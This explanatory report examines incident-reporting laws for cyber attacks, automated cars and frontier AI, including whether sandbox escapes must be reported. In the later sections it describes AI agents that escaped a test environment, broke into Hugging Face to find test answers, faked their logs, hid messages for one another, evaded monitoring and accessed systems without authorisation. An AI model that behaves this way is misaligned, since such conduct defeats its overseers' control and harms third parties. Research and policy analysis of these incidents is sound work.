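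The EU divides the process into more stages. Under Article 23 of NIS2, a cybersecurity directive that applied from October 2024, an organisation in a covered sector must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. It must say whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected. Within 72 hours of learning of the incident, it must add an initial assessment of the severity and any technical traces of the attacker. A final report, with the likely root cause and the remedies, is due within a month of that assessment. If the attack is continuing, the organisation sends a progress report instead and the final report later. The national authority should respond within 24 hours of the early warning, and give advice if the organisation asks for it.

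Fast reporting matters because attackers often use the same method on several victims. CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA)* explains that quick reports let the agency help the victim and warn others before they suffer a similar attack. If a power company finds an intruder on Monday, it may know by Tuesday which program the intruder exploited. That is enough to warn the program's other users, even if it takes weeks to learn how long the intruder had been there or what they copied.

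However, the people who can answer an agency's questions are usually also trying to get the intruder out. Congress therefore barred CISA from demanding the main report in less than 72 hours, and told it to weigh the need for information against the victim's ability to respond and investigate. The proposed rule may not strike this balance. CISA read the duty to send updates "promptly" as a 24-hour deadline, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Proposes Sweeping Cyber Incident Reporting for U.S. Companies*. During a long investigation, a security team could find something new every few days and face another 24-hour deadline each time.

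A regulator who wants both a fast warning and a reliable explanation has to ask for them separately. Reports due within 24 hours would consist largely of first guesses, but waiting up to 60 days for a fuller account would make the warning too late to protect the next victim.

| System | First notice | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| NRC (US reactors) | Within hours, by telephone | Written report within 60 days, with the cause and the correction |
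| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | 72 hours, or 24 hours after a ransom payment | Updates until the victim has resolved the incident |
| NIS2 (EU) | 24 hours, then a fuller notification at 72 hours | Final report a month later, with the likely root cause |
| Standing General Order (US automated cars) | Five days for serious crashes, monthly for lesser ones | An update on serious crashes, if the company receives new information |

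### Automated cars: which crashes count

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, has collected crash reports from makers and operators of automated cars since 2021 under its Standing General Order. This is probably the longest-running compulsory government record of failures in machines that AI controls. The order covers automated driving systems, such as the one in a Waymo robotaxi, which do all the driving within set limits. It also covers Level 2 driver assistance systems, which steer and control the car's speed but require a human to keep watching the road.

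NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, applies if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. The 30 seconds stop a company from leaving out a crash because the software handed control back to the driver just before impact. The company must report within five days of hearing about the crash if:

- someone died or went to hospital,
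- a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user,
- an air bag inflated, or
- a tow truck had to remove a vehicle, if the car had an automated driving system.

Companies must report less serious crashes of cars with automated driving systems monthly if the expected damage exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, they must report a crash only if their car hit something or was the only vehicle involved, so they no longer have to report it when another driver scratches a stationary robotaxi.

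The reporting deadline starts when a company learns of an alleged crash, for example from a newspaper or a customer's complaint, even if it hasn't checked the facts. NHTSA wants reports while the evidence is fresh, and it rejected calls for independent verification in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a May notice answering public comments on the order. A company that reports late or untruthfully faces a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

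The 2025 amendment reduced the reporting work for companies. NHTSA dropped a one-day deadline for the worst crashes, stopped requiring monthly reports from companies with nothing to report, and in most cases now accepts one report when several companies share responsibility for a car. It estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year complying with the order, down from 31,319. In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged, and it plans to make the order a permanent regulation. The current version otherwise expires in April 2028.

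NHTSA expects about 5,425 reports a year on crashes of cars with automated driving systems and 3,704 on crashes of cars with Level 2 driver assistance, plus a few hundred updates. The agency says the Level 2 figure matches what it has been receiving. It publishes the reports every month, but a company may ask it to keep the most informative part, the written account of the crash, confidential.

### What Cruise left out

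On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision and began to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres) underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day, as the order then required, and sent an update ten days after the crash. Neither report mentioned the dragging, although Cruise staff knew about it before they filed the first one. A reader would have concluded that a human driver had caused the collision and that the robotaxi had braked as well as it could. The fault in Cruise's software was in how the car behaved after the collision, so the reports left out the fact that other engineers and the regulator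 most needed.

California's motor vehicle department learned of the dragging from another government agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change how the software behaves after a crash. Its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 it paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and agreed to closer supervision, then admitted filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, citing cost and competition.

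The fines were trivial for a company that had spent billions. Losing permission to operate was a far heavier penalty, but a regulator can threaten it only where companies need permission, and most AI developers don't.

The case also shows a weakness in the order's rules on updates. Companies must correct a serious crash report when they receive new information, but NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that they don't have to look for any. Unlike a reactor operator, a car company never has to explain the cause under the order, so NHTSA has to open an investigation to get an explanation.

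### Crashes without miles

The order doesn't ask companies how many cars they run or how far the cars travel. NHTSA therefore can't adjust the counts for exposure, and it warns readers about this. Suppose two robotaxi companies file these figures, with the miles coming from somewhere else:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes reported | 90 | 12 |
| Miles driven | 60 million | 2 million |
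| Crashes per million miles | 1.5 | 6.0 |

Company A has more than seven times as many crashes in the public record as company B, but B's cars crash four times as often per mile. A journalist who ranked the two by number of reports would therefore mislead the public about which company's cars have the higher crash rate. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in rates, since the 95% range is about 1.2 to 1.8 crashes per million miles for A and about 3.1 to 10.5 for B.

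The national totals are misleading in the same way. NHTSA expects more reports about automated driving systems than about Level 2 systems, even though millions of vehicles have Level 2 systems and robotaxis are still comparatively rare. Robotaxis appear in so many reports partly because their reporting triggers are stricter and partly because they record nearly everything. The maker of a privately owned Level 2 car may never hear about a crash unless the owner calls.

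NHTSA examined this gap in its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot (a Level 2 system), which closed in April 2024. Tesla mostly learned of crashes from its cars only when an air bag or similar device fired, and air bags inflate in only about 18% of the crashes that US police record. A carmaker with weaker data links would learn of even fewer crashes, so its cars would look safer.

Some people who commented on the order asked NHTSA to collect mileage data. The agency refused in its May 2026 notice, describing the order as an "early-warning mechanism" rather than a way to compare companies. It can still ask for mileage once it investigates. This approach is reasonable for finding defects, since one alarming crash can justify an investigation whatever the crash rate. But it leaves whoever has the mileage data to work out whether these cars are safer than human drivers, which is the question most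 of the public cares about.

In practice, the company running the cars compares their safety with that of human drivers. In November 2026 Fortune reported Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June, which found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. For such comparisons, Waymo has generally taken its crashes from the reports it files under the federal crash-reporting order, added its own mileage, and used police data from the same cities as the human benchmark.

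Choosing a human benchmark requires judgement about unreported crashes and types of road. In earlier comparisons, Waymo raised the human crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. If it did the same here, leaving out that adjustment would shrink the 82% advantage to about 74%, which is still large. The adjustment is sensible because robotaxi companies report crashes that two human drivers might settle between themselves. The mix of roads also affects the comparison. If a fleet that drives only in cities has four crashes per million miles there and would have one on freeways, moving half its driving to freeways would cut its overall rate from 4.0 to 2.5 without making the cars any better.

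The comparison is much less informative about deaths. The United States had about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2024. That rate would mean about three deaths over the distance Waymo analysed, so a difference of one or two could easily be luck.

Insurance claims are a partial check on company reports, since injured people file them whether or not a company reports the crash. In 2024 the insurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with those for human drivers, and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo. Waymo staff co-wrote that study too. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people is strong by the standards of AI safety data, but outsiders can't reproduce the finding from the government's record alone.

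### From crash reports to recalls

NHTSA staff look for similar crashes in the crash reports, open an investigation and ask the company for more data. The company must recall the vehicles only if it or the agency concludes that there is a safety defect. For software, a recall usually means sending an update.

In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo after 22 reports of odd driving, including collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles. Most of the incidents were minor, but together they suggested that the software had trouble with a particular kind of object. A year later Waymo recalled 1,212 cars over 16 such collisions, having already installed the corrected software. This is about the best result a reporting system can produce, since the company fixed the fault before it injured anyone.

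A recall can also fail to solve the problem. In the Autopilot investigation, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and concluded that the system did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings. Four months later the agency opened another inquiry into whether the update had worked, because cars that had received it were still crashing. Continuing crash reports helped make that inquiry possible.

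Some failures never meet the trigger. In the autumn of 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo cars illegally passing stopped buses at least 19 times. The cars hit no one, so the order did not require a report. NHTSA began investigating in October after a video of a similar event in Atlanta, and Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December. The Austin school district counted at least five violations that had happened after Waymo updated its software to prevent them. NHTSA reviewed the order five months later and again declined to require reports of near misses, because of the extra work for companies.

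## Laws that require AI incidents to be reported

AI incident laws also list the events that must be reported. Most of these events involve serious harm and are harder to recognise than an air bag deployment. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 already require developers of the most capable models to report incidents. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | To whom | Deadline | In force |
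|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | National authorities | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | EU AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | "Without undue delay" | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
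| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | From January 2027 |

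### The two European duties

Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- someone dies or suffers serious harm to their health,
- critical infrastructure suffers a serious and irreversible disruption,
- someone breaches EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or
- property or the environment suffers serious harm.

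The word "indirectly" makes the definition fairly broad. If the hospital chatbot recommends 440 milligrams and the child's kidneys fail, the incident must be reported even though a nurse gave the dose. But if the pharmacist catches the error, nobody has to report it, because the definition excludes near misses.

Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Sidhu and colleagues list its reporting deadlines as two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious incidents. The European Commission published draft guidance on these reports in September 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025).

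The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported that month. Even then, Article 73 will require makers of chatbots that count as medical devices to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because they already report injuries under EU device law.

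Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that providers must track and document serious incidents and report them with possible corrective measures. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025 and promised that filing one would not count as an admission of wrongdoing.

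The Act doesn't say how long "without undue delay" is. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for companies that sign it, as OpenAI has. These include five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Act's own definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. The Commission's guidelines include them, but the guidelines aren't binding, as *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out.

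The Commission could do little about a provider that ignored Article 55 until its enforcement powers began in August 2026. The EU AI Act Newsletter reports that the Commission says it will use these powers when talks with a company are not enough. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking Article 55 or for supplying incomplete information. For high-risk systems, each member state sets the penalties for breaking Article 73.

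Officials must keep what companies tell them confidential, though the Commission may share it with governments outside the EU that have signed a confidentiality agreement. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that EU rules do not require an independent investigation, or require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. Other developers could therefore learn nothing from a report, even if it is accurate and on time.

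### Three American states

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the European figure. The law doesn't cover a developer that builds an equally capable model with less computing power. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object to New York's threshold because the danger from an agent depends on its autonomy, its tools and where people use it. They add that the developer of an open-weight model often can't see what goes wrong after others download it.

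California's Office of Emergency Services must provide a way for developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents. Counsel Stack, which reprints the statute, lists what a report has to contain:

- the date of the incident,
- the reasons it qualifies,
- a short, plain description, and
- whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

These requirements are very light. Unlike a nuclear operator, the developer doesn't have to explain the cause or say what it is doing to prevent another incident. It may amend its report if it learns more, but need not. Cruise's first report on the San Francisco crash, which left out the dragging, would easily have met these requirements.

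California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. In Illinois, they will have 72 hours from learning enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident happened, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois wording is usefully stricter, because a company can't delay the deadline by declining to conclude that an incident happened. In both states, a developer that finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

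Incident reports sent to California are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public can't read them. The emergency office or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security. Employees' reports under the AI law's whistleblower provisions are also exempt. Every year from 1 January 2027, the office must produce an anonymised summary that combines details of the incidents it has reviewed. Readers may still be able to identify the companies involved, because there are so few frontier developers.

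California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million). Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the law sets no fine if they don't. New York's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. A company with $20 billion in revenue could face a European fine of $600 million.

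New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. A new office called DIGIT will receive the incident reports, which have the same four parts as California's. The attorney general enforces the law, and people harmed in an incident can't sue under it, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk.

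Illinois also requires independent audits of frontier developers, and was the first state to do so. A developer must send each audit report to the emergency management agency and the attorney general within 30 days of receiving it, and publish a redacted copy. Auditors might find incidents that the developer never reported, which would give Illinois a check on incident reporting that California lacks.

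### The four kinds of critical safety incident

According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the three states define a critical safety incident as any one of the same four events.

**Theft of or tampering with a model.** Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury. Even if a foreign intelligence service stole an entire model, the developer would not have to report it under this heading unless the theft led to death or injury.

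**Catastrophic harm** occurs when a catastrophic risk comes true. The states define such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the incident can involve a model that helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or that carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without human supervision. The definition also includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user, according to the text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025).

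A **loss of control** incident occurs when a developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or bodily injury. Injury to one person is enough to qualify. Arnold and Llerena consider "loss of control" hard to define.

**Deception.** A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

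Under SB 53, theft and loss of control are reportable only if they cause an injury, and catastrophic harm only if it involves mass casualties or enormous property damage. Deception is the only category that can be reportable when nobody has been harmed, and even people who follow the law closely overlook it. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, summarised SB 53 as covering deaths, injuries and damage above $1 billion, without mentioning deception.

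The hospital chatbot's wrong dose would probably not be reportable in any of the three states, even if it killed the child. One death is too few to qualify as catastrophic harm, and confusing pounds with kilograms is unlikely to count as a loss of control. The states wrote these laws for disasters, but a regulator that receives reports only of disasters will learn little beyond what the press already covers.

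Arnold and Llerena also find the deception test circular. A developer often can't tell whether a model deceived it, or what the episode implies about catastrophic risk, until someone has investigated. But under the law, the company doesn't have to tell anyone there is something to investigate until it has answered those questions.

### China, South Korea and data protection law

China's rules cover a much wider range of content but focus much less on loss of control. Providers of generative AI must report illegal content, stop producing it and correct the model. Separate rules in force since November 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents on their networks, in most cases within four hours. A break-in by an AI agent would presumably qualify, but the company whose network it entered would have to report it.

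South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of the largest models must have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and must send the science ministry the results of their safety work. The government can therefore see how companies manage incidents, but companies do not have to report each one by a deadline. The ministry said it would wait at least a year before imposing fines.

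Data protection law can cover AI incidents, although it was not designed for them. In Britain and the EU, an organisation must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) concludes that this duty is the same when no human attacker was involved. But the duty, like that in China's cybersecurity rules, falls mainly on the organisation that was breached, which may not know whose agent was responsible.

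Where no law requires companies to report an incident, they decide when to disclose it. Fischer and Presta report that after one of OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, OpenAI waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

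### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable in California?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a sealed environment during an internal test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, and a more capable, unreleased model. The attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so only the deception trigger could have made it reportable.

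Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Arnold and Llerena had examined the deception test in July and found each part uncertain.

The first question is whether the agents deceived OpenAI. In July, Arnold and Llerena could find no public information on whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The agents may simply have used every available means to solve the task. In late August, outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, reported on the attack. Mission Local writes that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that they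 evaded automated security checks at both companies. Faking logs is about as clear a case of deceiving one's monitors as the law could require, and it became public only after Snow had testified.

SB 53's exception for evaluations applies only if the evaluation was designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack inside a closed environment and, as far as anyone has said, not whether they would deceive their own developer. Arnold and Llerena also think the exception arguably doesn't apply.

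The remaining condition is that the episode demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy, since a break-in with no injuries falls far short of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. They note that most improvements in AI increase what could go wrong, so greater ability alone can't be enough. However, California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control, and hundreds of agents had done so together. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the condition was met, but the company decides first, and it has a strong incentive to read the condition narrowly.

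The emergency office has not acted. In a statement that Mission Local published in September, it said that the law does not aim to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, believes that the stricter bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have covered the break-in. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI itself has asked California to toughen SB 53.

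California did not need an incident report to act against OpenAI. The attorney general announced an investigation, and on 16 November the state sued, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. But both steps came after Hugging Face and OpenAI had chosen to disclose the break-in.

### Did OpenAI have to tell the EU?

OpenAI notified the EU AI Office of the break-in. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the law required this, but warn that future incidents may not be reportable. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the break-in probably fell outside the Act's reporting rules. They disagree partly because the Act doesn't make clear which events count as serious incidents or whether it covers a model still in testing.

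On a strict reading, the break-in was not a serious incident, because it killed nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure and has not been shown to have done serious harm to property. The case for reporting it relies on the Commission's guidelines, which include cybersecurity breaches, and on the code of practice that OpenAI signed, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting such breaches. A court might not follow the guidelines, but a company that signed the code should expect the Commission to want a report. If the agents took personal data, lawyers could also argue that the break-in infringed EU rules protecting a fundamental right.

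The dispute about testing is over Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development of a model before the company puts it on the market. Küsters reads this together with Article 55 and concludes that Article 55 covers only models already on the market. OpenAI says the main driver of the attack was a research model that it never released. For that model, Küsters's reading of the text is more natural.

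OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, so at least one of the models was on the market. It is less clear whether a model's supporting role is enough to make the incident reportable.

The Commission told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. If so, Article 55 would cover many models the public has never seen. The Commission says it will decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty".

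Article 2(8)'s exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory. Hugging Face's servers were outside it, but OpenAI had planned for its agents to stay inside. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, argues that the exemption can't create a "regulatory black hole" whenever an experimental agent escapes. That is a good reason to change or clarify the law, but it doesn't settle what the present wording means.

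On balance, OpenAI had good grounds to notify the EU AI Office, because it had signed the code of practice and Sol was involved. The argument for a duty to notify would be much weaker if the unreleased model had acted alone and its developer had not signed the code. Küsters calls this gap structural, because developers run their most demanding tests before release.

OpenAI says it learned of the attack only after Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. If the reporting limits had run from that day, the 72-hour limit in the new state laws would have expired on 19 July, the code's five-day limit on 21 July and California's 15-day limit on 31 July. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. All these limits depend on the developer knowing what its agents have done, but in this case the victim noticed first.

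### Reports and investigations so far

California has had a reporting law for 11 months but can't show whether it works, and the first public summary isn't due until 2027. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53" and that none of the frontier companies had met the thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta reviewed the known cases of agents escaping their limits and found that none had clearly met the definition that the three states share.

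If the first summary lists no incidents, readers won't know whether nothing reportable happened, the companies interpreted the law narrowly, or someone broke it. Large developers must also send the emergency office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The office accepts these confidentially through its reporting page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. An official who reads them closely might anticipate a problem, but the public won't have that warning.

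The EU AI Office has received at least two notices from OpenAI, the one about Hugging Face and another about a dormant German-language wiki. OpenAI's agents had taken over the wiki in the spring and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Reuters established that the company's leaders had known for weeks.

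A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki but would not say when. Without that date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". It is also unclear which duty the report was meant to satisfy, since nobody has shown that the takeover caused measurable harm. Regnier said that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company intends to take, which is more than California's form requires.

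As its first regulatory step under its new powers, the Commission went beyond collecting reports and had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide by early September. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. The Commission also asked whether the agents had affected any organisations based in the EU. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

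On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. In such a case, the Commission would have to show that the research exemption doesn't apply, but not that the break-ins were serious incidents or that the reports were late.

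## Federal reporting of AI incidents in the United States

No federal law yet requires AI developers in general to report incidents. The White House has still demanded reports, three federal agencies have published voluntary advice on handling incidents, and two bills in Congress would make reporting mandatory.

Federal documents use President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence" or SI, so the "SI incidents" they describe involve today's AI systems.

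### The demand from the White House

In early October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's task force on AI, told developers to immediately disclose incidents involving their models and to remedy any harm. It did so after Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted visa applications to the State Department. The task force called disclosure a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, according to an Axios report cited in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The task force's statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

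The demand has no clear legal basis either. A task force can't create a legal duty by announcing one, because that takes a statute or an agency rule issued under one. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the task force as a group of advisers. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. A developer that ignored the demand would presumably break no federal law, though it might break a state or European one.

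Companies nevertheless have reasons to comply. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notice or inadequate corrections, and few developers want a dispute with the government, which can investigate them and also buys their products. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls the demand a rare effort by this administration to exert more power over AI companies. On 29 September the vice president had praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

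The demand is also too vague for companies to follow consistently. Aydogan describes it as covering "security incidents", and Gold as covering "rogue behavior". Neither phrase makes clear whether a developer should report a near miss, a harmful answer, or an agent that broke a rule without leaving the company's own computers. Companies also often learn about an incident in stages, so they could reasonably ask at what point they are expected to report it "immediately".

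The task force assigned Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for reporting AI incidents (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The process should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. On 12 November, Michael told the task force about progress on national standards for developers' incident reports, according to The Express Tribune.

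On 3 December the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed a voluntary accord in September, would each hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The companies also agreed to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments with dates, none of which concerns incident reporting. The task force has given itself until about 12 February, 120 days after its October meeting, to settle how the government should handle AI.

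### Liability and the incentive to report

The administration's approach to liability may work against its demand for reports. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, describes how the administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Developers that expect to pay for the damage their agents do have good reason to control them, but, as McGregor argues, fear of lawsuits also discourages candid reports.

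A memo dated 7 December gives federal agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reports of cyber threats, according to *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (Stan, 2026). The agencies are to propose ways to reduce the liability that companies can face for reporting, including for incidents they have no duty to disclose. Companies would still have to fix the weaknesses they report.

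The memo covers companies generally, but its protection makes most sense for the victims of attacks. A power company that reports a break-in usually hasn't harmed anyone deliberately or through something it designed. If the same promise covered a developer whose agent broke into the power company, it might protect the developer and harm the victim. Agencies could avoid this by promising not to use the report itself against the developer, while leaving the victim free to sue using other evidence.

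It isn't clear how much protection companies have in the meantime. The Express Tribune reported in November that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that exchange threat information, would expire in December. Stan writes that Congress had already let the act's liability protections lapse in January.

### The agencies' voluntary practices

On 16 October, the day after the task force's first meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. It is mainly for organisations whose highly capable agents work on long tasks with little human supervision, though the agencies say it may also suit companies that deploy such agents.

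Its most useful contribution may be its definition of a control incident, in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits set by their operator or measures that keep humans in charge. The limits can be explicit or implicit, so an action can qualify even if nobody had told the agent not to take it. The definition doesn't require harm to anyone, and it includes actions that affect only the developer's own systems.

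A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. If an agent finds a password that would let it out of its test environment, but an engineer cancels the password before the agent uses it, that is a near miss. Using the password to get out would be a control incident, even if the agent did nothing once outside.

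A control incident differs from a cyberattack in where the trouble starts. In a control incident, an AI system is the source. In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target. A single event can be both, as these examples show:

| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal copies a company's files with a stolen password | No | Yes |
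| An agent leaks files because an attacker hid instructions in a web page | No, because the attacker instructed it | Yes |
| An agent leaves its test environment and breaks into another company's network | Yes | Yes |
| An agent that may only draft payments sends one | Yes | Not necessarily |

The rule about instructions excludes ordinary crime, but it can be hard to apply. A developer may need days to establish whether an agent acted unprompted or obeyed a hidden message, and until then it won't know whether it has a control incident to report. A reporting rule based on this definition should therefore set a deadline that runs from when the developer discovers the action, not from when it can explain it.

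NSA (2026) described control incidents more narrowly in its press release of 20 October, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A company that relied on the press release might not report an incident in which an agent disabled the company's own monitoring but affected nobody else. The full definition includes such incidents, which are probably among the most important for studying loss of control.

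The definition leaves out many other failures. For example, the hospital chatbot that confuses pounds with kilograms only answers questions, so it isn't an agent and its errors don't count as control incidents, even if they harm many children.

### From evidence to publication

The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Suppose an agent sends $40,000 to a real supplier while a developer is testing it on a company's accounts. Four of the ten practices deal with what the developer should find out and whom it should tell:

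1. **Collect, retain and analyse evidence.** The developer would need the agent's instructions, the commands it issued and the bank's record of the transfer.
2. **Coordinate with affected parties.** The supplier and the bank may be able to return the money, and they may know things that the developer doesn't.
3. **Notify the government.** Officials could then check whether other developers' agents had done the same.
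4. **Share information publicly.** Companies that run similar tests could look for the same fault.

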